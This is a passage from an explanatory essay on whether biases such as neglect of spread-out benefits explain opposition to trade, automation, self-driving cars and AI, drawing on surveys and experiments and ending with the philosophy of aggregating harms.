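Rodríguez Chatruc, Stein and Vlaicu (2021) ran a similar experiment in 18 Latin American countries. A positive message about lower prices and more variety made people more likely to believe that trade lowers prices but no more likely to support trade, so ignorance of the benefit cannot be the whole explanation. But the message also made people more worried about low wages, which may have offset some of its appeal. As in the United States, a message about job losses lowered support.

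*How Employment Framing Affects Trade Preferences* (Rodríguez Chatruc, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that tested only messages about jobs, with 27,310 responses from 18 Latin American countries. In the control group, 81 percent supported expanding trade. The table shows how each message changed that figure.

| Message | Change in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Expanding trade may reduce jobs at firms that compete with imports | −6.7 |
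| The same, but supposing the government compensates the workers | −8.5 |
| Expanding trade may increase jobs at exporting firms | +3.6 |
| Restricting trade may reduce jobs at exporting firms | About 0 |

Good news can therefore raise support when it concerns jobs. It raised support by 3.6 points, while bad news lowered it by 6.7, but 81 percent of people already supported trade, so good news could win over only the other 19 percent. The rise equals about a fifth of the opponents, and the fall equals about a twelfth of the supporters. Loss aversion does not explain the pattern well either, because the last message, which presented export jobs as something to lose, had no detectable effect.

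None of these messages described a particular worker, so the results do not depend on an identifiable victim. The results fit neglect of spread-out benefits better, because people responded to jobs at exporting firms but not to lower prices for everyone. Still, people may think a job matters more than cheaper goods. The messages did not say how many jobs or how much money was at stake, so nobody can tell whether people gave prices too little weight.

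### Thinking as a worker and as a consumer

In late 2020, Stantcheva surveyed 2,148 Americans in the labour force. She asked some about the foreign goods they bought and others whether foreign competition might cost them their job. In an earlier survey of 1,771 Americans, some participants instead watched a short video about the effects of trade. The table shows how each set of questions and each video changed support for freer trade, which was 63 percent in the control group.

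| Prompt or video | Change in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Questions about their own purchases | +3 (not significant) |
| Questions about risks to their own job | −7 |
| Video on how trade makes firms more productive | +13 |
| Video on who wins and loses, and how to help the losers | 0 |
| Video combining both subjects | +4 (not significant) |

Thinking about job risks clearly lowered support. Thinking as a consumer may have made no difference, but the result is compatible with anything from a slight fall in support to a rise of about 7 points.

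The political scientists Megumi Naoi and Ikuo Kume found a similar pattern in Japan, in an experiment during the 2008 recession. Images that encouraged people to think as producers increased opposition to food imports, especially among those who feared losing their jobs. Images that encouraged people to think as consumers had no effect. Naoi and Kume suggested that people worried about their jobs saw farmers' situation as similar to their own.

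Reacting more strongly to job risks than to lower prices may be sensible. Someone who saves $11 a month from freer trade gains $132 a year. If trade also raises their yearly chance of losing $15,000 by 0.9 percentage points, their expected loss is $135 a year, so they could care more about the job than the prices without exaggerating the danger. But only 19 percent of Stantcheva's respondents thought their job was likely to be outsourced, moved abroad or automated, so this calculation cannot account for everyone who opposes trade.

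### When good news backfires

Alfaro and colleagues surveyed about 18,000 Americans between 2018 and 2022. Some participants read a short summary of research on trade, with a graph, while a control group read nothing. Everyone answered several questions about trade policy, which the researchers combined into one measure of protectionism. The table shows how each summary changed people's answers.

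| Summary | Support for more import limits (points) | Support for more free trade agreements (points) | Combined protectionism (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports cost manufacturing jobs | +8.1 | −3.9 | +0.18 |
| Imports led to more jobs in services | +1.6 (not significant) | −0.4 (not significant) | +0.06 |
| Imports lowered prices | +5.5 | −0.2 (not significant) | +0.09 |
| Tariffs raised prices | +3.5 | −0.4 (not significant) | +0.08 |

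All three summaries favourable to trade made people more protectionist on the combined measure, with effects a third to a half as large as that of the summary about lost manufacturing jobs. Alfaro and colleagues call this a backfire effect. It was small and did not appear in every answer, since none of the favourable summaries detectably lowered support for free trade agreements.

Simple misunderstanding does not seem to explain the effect, which also appeared among participants who correctly remembered whether they had read about jobs or prices. Removing references to China or the word "cheaper", which might suggest poor quality, made little difference.

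Alfaro and colleagues offer two explanations, each for a different group. People who read quickly may respond mainly to what the subject brings to mind, such as lost jobs or China. Among participants who spent less than the median time on the summary, all three favourable summaries increased protectionism. Among slower readers, the average effects were smaller, and only the effect of the summary about lower prices was still significant.

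Slower readers were also more likely to support a political party, and their reactions depended on which party. Republicans became more protectionist after reading about the benefits of trade, while Democrats moved slightly the other way, although only one of the Democratic shifts was even marginally significant. Alfaro and colleagues suggest that people respond to evidence against their existing view by holding that view more strongly. Participants who wanted more import limits mainly cited competition for American jobs and concern about China. Far fewer said the research had failed to persuade them.

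This account is plausible, but the experiment did not randomly assign reading speed or party. The difference from the control group may also have another explanation. Every summary began by asking how globalisation and imports had affected workers and households, while the control group read no introduction. The subject itself may have reminded people of lost jobs, whatever evidence followed. To test this, researchers could give the control group a neutral text about growing imports.

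Two other studies found no sign that people react against evidence. In Latin America, Rodríguez Chatruc and colleagues found that favourable messages worked best on people who started with negative views. *Learning About Trade* (She, 2023) asked 4,001 Americans to predict how a 30 percent cut in imports would affect jobs or wages for people like them, then showed some of them researchers' estimates. Those who saw the estimates moved their predictions about 60 to 70 percent of the way towards them, with no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

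The study's estimates came from research on job losses caused by Chinese imports, so many participants learned that cutting imports would increase employment. Support for keeping imports at their current level was 35 percent among those who saw the estimates and about 44 percent in the control group. The study therefore shows that people of both parties can learn from evidence about jobs, but it did not test how they respond to evidence about lower prices.

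Some arguments for trade do raise support. Stantcheva's video on productivity raised support by 13 points. Rho and Tomz (2015) report in *Why Don't Trade Preferences Reflect Economic Self-Interest?* that support for protectionism fell sharply when people read the classical economic case for free trade. Hiscox found that support for trade rose when people learned that most leading economists favoured freer trade. Bearce and Moya (2020) report in *Why Is the Mass Public Not More Supportive of Free Trade?* that information about employment made attitudes more favourable, while information about lower prices had no measurable effect.

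The difference may come from how well the message explains the benefit. Participants spent only about half a minute on each of Alfaro and colleagues' summaries. The summary about jobs also said that imports from China had led the United States to specialise in services, which could remind readers of factory closures. The Latin American message about export jobs contained nothing similar.

### Does compensation make trade more acceptable?

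If people oppose trade because it hurts the losers, a promise to compensate the losers should reduce opposition. Stantcheva found that 62 percent of respondents thought appropriate policies could do this. Those who thought so were 12 points more likely to support freer trade than otherwise similar people who did not. Many of them believed that trade increased inequality or hurt some workers, but wanted the government to help those workers rather than restrict imports.

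This is only a correlation, and people who already like trade may be more willing to believe that its harms are easy to fix. The video about winners and losers, which described job losses, cheaper goods and ways to help displaced workers, provides better evidence. It did not change support for trade but increased support for redistribution, which includes help for such workers. Because the video covered all three subjects, we cannot separate the effect of describing that help from the effects of the other two.

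In Latin America, support fell slightly more when the message also mentioned compensation, by 8.5 points compared with 6.7 when it mentioned only job losses. Rodríguez Chatruc and colleagues suggest that mentioning compensation drew more attention to the harm, or that people expected to pay for it through higher taxes or cuts to other programmes. The experiment did not test either explanation.

People may also doubt that the government will keep its promise. Fernandez and Rodrik's argument implies that the winners can stop paying once a reform is in force. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main US programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition, stopped certifying new groups of workers in July 2022 because Congress had not renewed it. The Latin American question asked people to suppose that compensation would be paid, but some may have found this hard to believe.

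### Other reasons to oppose trade

Self-interest explains part of the opposition. In Stantcheva's survey, people who thought trade had made them worse off were 22 points less likely to support freer trade, and people in industries exposed to foreign competition were 7 points less likely. Dolan and Milner found that low-skilled workers were more likely than high-skilled ones to support trade in 36 African countries, where economic theory predicts that trade will help low-skilled workers most. Rodríguez Chatruc's *How Do Pro- and Anti-Trade Messages Affect Public Opinion?* reports that messages about job losses had more effect in Latin American countries with high unemployment, where people may have had better reason to fear losing their jobs.

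Better information can make self-interest matter more. Rho and Tomz found that when people learned who gains and loses from trade, selfish reactions outweighed altruistic ones. Ignorance may therefore hide some self-interested opposition as well as some self-interested support.

National loyalty can lead people to reject trade even when it increases total gains. In an experiment published in 2017, the political scientists Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim varied which countries would gain or lose from a trade policy. Americans gave more weight to gains for Americans than to gains for foreigners. Some preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its trading partner over one that helped both. They knew about the foreigners' gains because the experimenters had told them.

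Distrust of China adds to opposition to trade in the United States. When Stantcheva asked whether the United States should be cautious about trading with any countries, 69 percent of respondents named China. These respondents were more likely to have faced competition from Chinese imports, so their distrust may partly reflect economic experience. She found more opposition to imports from China than to imports from a similar, imaginary country. But Alfaro and colleagues' summaries had much the same effect without the word "China", although readers may have thought of China anyway.

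Opinion on trade also depends on the cause of a job loss, even when the loss is the same. Alfaro and colleagues report that Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik asked people to consider layoffs at a fictional factory and varied the cause. Demand for import restrictions was particularly strong when the company had moved production abroad, compared with causes such as new technology or bad management. It was stronger still when the jobs went to a developing country instead of a rich one. If people cared only about the concentrated cost, the destination would not matter. They may think competition from low-paid workers is unfair, or may see import restrictions as a more suitable remedy for jobs that have moved abroad.

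Only 46 percent of Stantcheva's control group thought trade had lowered the prices of goods they regularly bought. Doubt about this is understandable, because shoppers cannot see what prices would have been without trade. But people who believed that trade lowered prices were only 3 percentage points more likely to support it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The question did not ask how much prices had fallen, so these people might still have thought the saving was small.

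### After the tariffs of 2025

Bearce and Moya suggested that Americans overlooked the price benefits of trade partly because prices had been stable. In 2025, the Trump administration raised the average US tariff to its highest level since the 1930s, and news outlets widely covered the effect on prices. If people had merely failed to notice the benefits of cheap imports, higher prices should have made trade more popular.

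Trade did become more popular, but the timing does not fit this explanation well. In February 2025, Gallup found that 81 percent of Americans saw foreign trade as more of an opportunity than a threat, up from 61 percent a year earlier. Most of the new tariffs had not yet taken effect, so people could not have been reacting to higher prices in shops, though some may have expected them. The Pew Research Center found that disapproval of the tariff increases was 59 percent in April and 61 percent in August, so opinion hardly changed as the costs began to reach shoppers.

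Politics may explain these polls better than prices do. Guisinger (2019) argues in *Trade Policy is Back in the News* that Americans' views on trade follow their party loyalties rather than determine them. Many people may have opposed the tariffs because they opposed Donald Trump. Status quo bias could have contributed too, since a new tariff is a policy change that leaves shoppers worse off. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary what people knew about prices while keeping the tariff and the politician the same.

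## Do these biases explain opinion on automation, self-driving cars and AI?

Like trade, automation can lower prices for many buyers and put a few workers out of work. In most of the trade experiments, telling people about lower prices did not increase their support for trade. If this is because people neglect spread-out benefits, they should also neglect price cuts from automation.

### Price cuts that are hard to miss

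Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, found that people do take such price cuts into account. In March 2022 they surveyed 8,033 people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States about a manufacturer that introduces a new computer-based technology.

Two-thirds of the participants took part in a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a scenario at once. Each person saw four tables showing the product, its price, and the number and pay of high-skilled and low-skilled workers. For example, a car might stay at $25,000 or fall to $20,000 or $12,500, and the firm might keep 150 of its 200 low-skilled workers or only 50. Because a computer combined these features at random, the researchers could compare all the tables with one price to all those with another, and differences in the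 other features would roughly cancel out.

Participants rated how much they agreed that the firm's decision was fair, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.52 when the price halved and 3.19 when it did not change. No change in jobs or wages made as large a difference. Participants also thought automation was fairer when fewer people lost their jobs. Pay cuts lowered the ratings, but pay rises did not increase them. Loss aversion could explain this, but the cuts affected workers who earned $30,000 and the rises went to workers who earned $100,000, so participants may instead have cared more about the lower-paid group.

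These participants clearly did not overlook the benefit to consumers. But a saving of $12,500 on a car is nearly as large as the loss to each worker in the worked example, and 250 times the gain to each winner. The result might have been different if the price had fallen by 2 percent. The tables showed the old and new prices side by side, with the technology as the cause, which made the saving easier to notice than it would be in a shop. They also left out how many people would buy the product, so the experiment did not test whether participants could add up small gains across a large population.

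Participants may also have been judging who received the gains. In every version, they read that the technology would lower production costs, so a firm that left its price unchanged would keep the savings. A firm that halved its price would share them with customers, which could seem fairer regardless of the total gain.

The remaining participants read one of two short texts instead of the tables. One covered only the costs and quoted an employee who expected up to 150 people to lose their jobs. The other said that prices could fall and that some jobs would be gained and others lost, but gave no figures. The average fairness rating was 3.23 for the text about costs, 3.68 for the vague text and 3.37 for the tables. Rather than neglecting the benefits, people who read the vague text may have imagined larger ones than the tables showed.

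All three groups still gave similar support to each of eight government policies, including a tax on automation and a basic income, and liked retraining best. People's views of a firm's fairness may therefore be a poor predictor of whether they would vote to restrict automation.

### Hopeful and fearful messages about AI

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. In the control group, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. Other participants first read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictional politician. The table shows how each statement changed people's answers, in percentage points.

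| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement had a larger effect than the optimistic one, even though it had fewer people to persuade. It won over about a fifth of those who would otherwise have opposed intervention, while the optimistic statement won over only about 4 percent of those who would otherwise have supported it.

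However, the question did not specify what kind of intervention. The optimistic politician promised policies to promote AI, so participants who found the statement convincing might still have wanted politicians to intervene. The same statement raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.3 points. The fall of 2.6 points therefore probably understates how much the statement made people more favourable to AI.

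Battiston and colleagues found no sign of the backfire effect that appeared in one of the trade experiments. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention mainly among people who started out pessimistic. But when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in the policies they supported.

Participants seem to have been thinking mostly about other people's jobs, because none of the statements significantly changed how likely they thought they were to lose their own. Battiston and colleagues describe the public as overly pessimistic about employment, but economists disagree about how many jobs AI will eliminate or create. The survey shows that people know little about the technology; for example, only 24 percent knew that language models work by prediction. However, someone can misunderstand how a language model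 works and still be right that it will reduce employment.

### The same layoffs with different causes

As in the trade experiment about a fictional factory, the cause of a layoff affects what people want the government to do. In *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) had 3,154 Americans read a news article about layoffs at a car plant in Michigan. In different versions, the company moved the work abroad, moved it to other American states, or replaced the workers with technology from either American or foreign firms. Participants then rated three government responses from 0 to 100: higher unemployment benefits, tariffs on imported cars and limits on automation.

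Total support for the three responses was about 12 points higher, out of a possible 300, when the work went abroad than when American technology replaced the workers. Unemployment benefits made up a smaller share of that support when the work went abroad, about 36 percent compared with 39 percent for American technology. Limits on automation received a slightly larger share when the technology was foreign.

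Chaudoin and Mangini attribute this to economic nationalism. They argue that many Americans want their country to be self-sufficient, so they would rather compensate the workers than restrict an industry in which the country leads the world. Ignorance of the cause is a less likely explanation because the article stated it, although more than a third of participants could not correctly identify the cause of the layoffs afterwards. The differences were also small.

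In *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, Wu (2023) reports that Americans viewed technology favourably in a decade of surveys, despite worrying about jobs. In an experiment, people responded to the threat from technology by supporting restrictions on foreigners, which they believed could improve pay and job prospects for American workers. Concentrated job losses from automation may therefore increase opposition to trade or immigration more than opposition to automation itself.

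### Managers who learn about job losses

Managers can slow the spread of AI even if voters do nothing, because they influence whether their teams use it. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2025 experiment in which about 2,000 American and British managers each watched one of three two-minute videos. One summarised research on how AI raises productivity, another summarised research on how it replaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

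The video about replacing workers reduced managers' intentions to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of the managers who saw it scored below the neutral group's average. The video about productivity had no significant average effect.

Managers may have given too little weight to the benefits, but they may also have known about them already. More than 70 percent had positive views of AI before the experiment, and only 13 percent expected it mainly to replace workers, so the video about job losses gave them more new information than the one about productivity. The productivity video did make managers whose teams used little AI more willing to argue for it, which supports the second explanation.

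The video about job losses also reduced managers' plans to hire more staff, by 0.2 standard deviations, which would be odd if they had wanted only to protect jobs. Merritt and colleagues suggest that the managers preferred to keep things as they were. That could be status quo bias, but a manager who has just learned that AI may soon do some of the team's work has a good reason to delay hiring until the effects are clearer. In all of these answers, managers were reporting what they intended to do, just after watching a video.

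### Self-driving cars and the people they save

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber on a test drive in Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving vehicle (Evans 2018, *Self-driving cars can't be perfectly safe*). About 37,000 people died on American roads that year, but *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan 2021) points out that no other death received nearly as much attention. The paper also cites polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018.

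Herzberg was an identified victim, unlike the people self-driving cars might save. But her death was also evidence about how safe the cars were. American roads had about one death per 90 million miles driven, and Uber's test cars had covered only a few million. One death in so few miles did not prove that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers, but it gave people a good reason to worry.

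Much better evidence is now available. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares their crashes, including those that were not Waymo's fault, with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
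|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |

Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Nobody can say who would have been hurt in the 840 or so injury crashes that did not happen.

Waymo made these calculations itself, but they rely on crash reports that federal rules require and other researchers can check. The human figures come from police records, which miss many crashes, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have had about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. More importantly, the comparison covers only surface streets in a few cities. The cars have also driven too few miles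 to show much about deaths, since at the national rate human drivers would have had only about three over that distance.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars were safer overall than human drivers. The cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile, based on about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin their crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, but the Austin figures probably cover few miles because Waymo opened its service there to the public only in 2025.

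### Why people demand more than average safety

People may not accept a self-driving car that is only somewhat safer than the average driver. Shariff and colleagues asked 1,745 Americans how safe a car would have to be for them to ride in it. Some answered about a self-driving car and others about a car with a human driver whose safety record they could see. Only 11 percent would accept a self-driving car that had 10 percent fewer accidents than the average driver.

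One reason is that most people think they drive better than average. The typical participant believed that 66 percent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In a second survey, of 896 people, the typical participant claimed to be safer than 76 percent of American drivers. Most people can't be in roughly the top quarter, although most can have fewer accidents than average if a few dangerous drivers cause a large share of them.

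Overconfidence does not seem to fully explain why people demand more safety from self-driving cars than from human drivers. In an experiment with 1,925 people, Shariff and colleagues told half of them that people tend to overrate themselves. This lowered their ratings of their own driving from the 73rd to the 61st percentile. They then accepted less safe human drivers, but the level of safety they required of self-driving cars did not fall significantly. Overall, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers, compared with 68 percent for a human driver. Shariff and colleagues attribute the difference to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a computer even when it performs as well as a person.

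People may also react badly when a safety device causes harm. In earlier research, participants preferred a vaccine that failed 2 percent of the time to one that failed 1 percent of the time but had a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm itself. If the harms are equally bad, the second vaccine is almost twice as safe. A car meant to prevent crashes may provoke a similar reaction when it causes one.

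However, some of these demands are reasonable. The average accident rate includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A careful, sober driver could increase their risk by switching to a car that is only 10 percent better than average. The participants were also choosing a ride for themselves, which is different from deciding whether the government should allow the cars. Someone could refuse to ride in one and still want drunk drivers to use them. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) describes a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did, perhaps because other people's driving puts them at greater risk.

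Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that allowing self-driving cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. The estimate depends partly on the cars improving faster once many of them are on the road. Some of the benefit could be lost if early crashes turned the public against the cars.

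### How regulators respond to incidents

Arizona suspended Uber's tests about a week after Herzberg's death. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. The state also accused Cruise of withholding information about the crash, so officials had reasons to act besides sympathy for the victim.

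In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), several of its cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, so an identified victim cannot explain the decision. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers also excludes freeways, so its good record on city streets does not show whether its cars were safe on freeways.

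Regulators have another reason to take a single incident seriously, because cars that run the same software may all make the same mistake, whereas one human driver's mistake is little evidence about how others drive. Suspending a service while engineers look for the fault can therefore be sensible, even if the cars are safer on average than human drivers. But passengers may travel in more dangerous cars in the meantime, and a regulator who ignored that risk would be neglecting statistical victims.

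### Data centres and their neighbours

A data centre, a building full of computers that run AI and other online services, can impose costs on its neighbours, while most people who use those services live elsewhere. Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks local opposition to data centres, estimated that this opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large project after residents raised concerns about water and electricity.

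People can oppose data centres without being biased. Residents who expect noise, higher bills or less water have a selfish reason to object, and an AI user in another state has little reason to attend the council meeting. Some of the costs are spread out too. If a data centre raises electricity prices, every customer of the local utility may pay slightly more. People who object to higher prices for everyone have noticed a small cost to many people, so they are not neglecting spread-out effects in general.

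Local governments can also gain a lot of tax revenue. Wu, Han and Ren (2025), in *What AI Speaks for Your Community*, used language models to simulate how residents of two American counties would weigh these effects. Water use and utility bills were the main concerns, and tax revenue was an important benefit. But the results depended heavily on the model. For the same Texas county, 91 percent of the residents simulated by one model expected good economic effects, compared with 20 percent of those simulated by another. The study is therefore weak evidence of what real residents think.

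### Who gains from AI, and who bears the risk?

Americans have become more negative about AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39 percent think it does more harm than good, up from 31 percent in 2025, while only 9 percent think it does more good than harm. The share who expect it to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years rose from 73 to 79 percent. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them.

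One reading is that these people overlook spread-out benefits. AI may bring cheaper services, faster medical research and safer cars to many people, while the losses fall heavily on groups such as translators and illustrators. A translator who loses work knows the cause, but a patient whose medicine arrives a year sooner may never learn that AI helped develop it. On this view, AI resembles the reform in the worked example, and the polls show the kind of opposition that these biases would produce.

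But many people expect the opposite tradeoff, with most of the gains going to a few companies and their owners and the risks falling on everyone. Only 27 percent of Americans told Gallup that they trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

If AI's benefits go mainly to a few people while its risks fall on everyone, neglect of spread-out effects should make people too favourable to it. Suppose a new system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth. Each person's risk would be about the same as an American's risk of dying on the roads in a year, which most people accept without much thought. Across 8 billion people, though, the expected number of deaths would be 800,000. Nobody could name the victims in advance, so the identifiable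 victim effect would also lead people to worry too little. Public concern about such a risk would therefore exist despite these biases.

Some critics of AI do not think consumers will benefit at all. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians that sorted people into four groups by who they thought would win and lose from AI. Supporters expected lower prices, better products and tools that help workers. People who saw AI as a threat expected it to replace workers and harm consumers, and favoured policies to prevent or delay job losses. This second group may be wrong about prices, but they are not simply overlooking a benefit they expect.

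Opinion also depends on more than gains and losses. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 examples, from romantic relationships with robots to AI that decides criminal sentences. Five qualities accurately predicted how acceptable people found each one: whether it seemed risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it seemed to reduce accountability. The predictions remained accurate when the researchers gave equal weight to the views of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it. This check matters because people who already disliked a use might have been quicker to call it dishonest.

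A poll that asks whether AI does more harm than good cannot separate these concerns. Researchers could instead describe an AI system with fixed total gains and losses, and vary whether the gains went to its owners or reached the public through lower prices. People should like the system less when the public receives the gains if they neglect spread-out benefits, but more if they mainly object to a few owners getting rich. The higher fairness ratings for firms that cut their prices suggest that people would like it more, but in that experiment the total gains were not fixed, and the savings were far too large to overlook.

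## Is it a mistake to give extra weight to the few who lose most?

Someone can accept every figure in the worked example and still reject the reform because of the harm to the 2,000 workers. Some of Baron and Jurney's participants similarly voted against laws they thought beneficial. Rejecting the reform for this reason is a mistake only if a dollar lost by a worker deserves no more weight than a dollar gained by a shopper. The worker's dollar might deserve more weight because losing it does more harm, or because it is unfair to impose large losses on a few people so that everyone else can gain a little.

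### What a dollar is worth

Most people get less from an extra dollar the more they already have. In *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, Stefánsson gives the example of shoes, where a first pair is worth far more to its owner than an eleventh. Economists call the benefit a person gets from something its utility. A standard formula, constant relative risk aversion, makes the utility of an extra dollar proportional to 1/c^η, where c is income and η sets how fast that utility falls as income rises. If η is 0, an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. If η is 1, it is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. If η is 2, it is worth four times as much to that person, and if η is 3, eight times as much.

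Suppose everyone in the worked example starts with an income of $40,000 a year. Each winner's income rises to $40,050, and each worker's falls to $25,000. When η is 1, utility is the natural logarithm of income, so each winner gains ln(40,050/40,000), or about 0.00125, and each worker loses ln(40,000/25,000), or about 0.47. In total, the million winners gain 1,249 and the 2,000 workers lose 940. For other values of η, utility is c^(1−η)/(1−η), where c is income, measured in multiples of $40,000 to keep the totals comparable.

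| Coefficient (η) | Total gains | Total losses | More good than harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (money alone) | 1,250 | 750 | Yes |
| 1 | 1,249 | 940 | Yes |
| 2 | 1,248 | 1,200 | Barely |
| 3 | 1,248 | 1,560 | No |

A person who opposes the reform because they think it does more harm than good is wrong if the coefficient is below about 2.15 and right if it is above that. In 2008, the economists Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell used surveys of happiness in more than 50 countries to estimate a coefficient of about 1.26. At that value, the reform does more good than harm by a comfortable margin.

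But the result also depends on the workers' starting incomes. If they started on $30,000 while the winners had $40,000, their losses would come to 1,386 even with a coefficient of 1, and the reform would fail. If an experiment doesn't state the workers' incomes, participants have to imagine them, and someone who pictures low-paid workers may reject the reform without misjudging anything.

### Could the winners compensate the losers?

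In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks looked for a way to judge reforms without comparing one person's utility with another's. Under Kaldor's test, a reform passes if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. Under a version associated with Hicks, it passes if the losers could not afford to pay the winners to give it up. The worked example passes both tests, since $30 from each winner would cover the workers' losses, and the workers could offer each winner at most $30, less than the $50 each would want.

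Kaldor's example was the repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain. He argued that economists could show that repeal made full compensation possible, but that whether landowners should receive any was a political question.

If the winners actually compensate the losers, a million people gain $20, nobody loses, and the reform passes whatever the coefficient is. If they don't, the test shows only that the gains are larger in dollars, as the first row of the table already does. A policy that took $15,000 from a poor family and gave $15,001 to a billionaire would pass the same test.

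Defenders of the test can reply that a government adopts many reforms, so people who lose from one will gain from others. This argument works poorly for concentrated costs, because a worker who loses $15,000 a year would need to gain from 300 similar reforms to break even.

Opposition to a reform that doesn't compensate the losers is therefore weak evidence of bias. It is still weak evidence if the government has promised compensation but people doubt they will get it, as may have happened in the Latin American trade experiment.

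### One death or a great many migraines

Adding up utility lets tiny gains outweigh a terrible loss if enough people receive them. Philosophers test this idea, called aggregation, with a choice between saving one person from death and sparing a large number of people a short, mild migraine. Someone who accepts full aggregation thinks that preventing enough migraines would be better than saving the one person. Kneer and Viehoff write in *Partial Aggregation* that many philosophers find this so implausible that they reject any theory that implies it.

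Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, uses a chain of comparisons to defend the view that enough small harms can outweigh a large one. Enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, and enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle. The chain continues through worse injuries until enough severe mutilations are worse than one death. If every comparison is true, some number of headaches is worse than a death. A critic who rejects that conclusion must say which comparison is false, or accept that A can be worse than B and B worse than C without A being worse than C.

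Norcross adds that most people already accept exchanges of this kind. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives, but few people think the government has a duty to impose one, even though drivers gain mainly convenience from higher limits. A critic might answer that every driver shares both the risk and the convenience, but Norcross points out that some victims are children or pedestrians, who did not choose the risk and may gain nothing from faster traffic.

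The economist John Harsanyi offered another argument for adding up. He thought a fair decision-maker should choose as if nobody knew which person they would turn out to be. In the worked example, each person would then face a 0.2 percent chance of losing $15,000 and would otherwise gain $50. People with a coefficient of 2 would accept that gamble, but people with a coefficient of 3 would refuse it. The workers might object that they already know they are the ones who would lose.

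T. M. Scanlon takes that reply seriously in his theory, contractualism. He judges actions by whether people could justify them to one another "on grounds that they, if appropriately motivated, could not reasonably reject", and he compares objections one person at a time. In his best-known example, equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in a television station and is giving him very painful shocks. Freeing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should free him immediately no matter how many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable.

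On this view, a worker's objection to losing $15,000 a year is much stronger than any one winner's objection to going without $50. The main argument for this view is that nobody experiences the total gain. A million people gain $50 each, but no single person gains $50 million, so there is no one whose need could justify the loss to the worker.

However, the same method would let one worker's $15,000 loss block a reform that gave a million people $14,000 each. It is also hard to explain with this method why rescuers should save five people instead of one, since all six have equally strong claims. Zhang (2024) argues in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* that Scanlon's solution to this problem fails, but that person-by-person reasoning can still support counting the people on each side in some conflicts but not in others.

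### Adding up only the claims that are large enough

Partial aggregation adds up people's claims in some conflicts but not others. In Alex Voorhoeve's version, a smaller claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, but no number of migraines can. The reform would fail if a $50 gain is too small to count against a $15,000 loss. If each winner gained $5,000 instead, their gains might count.

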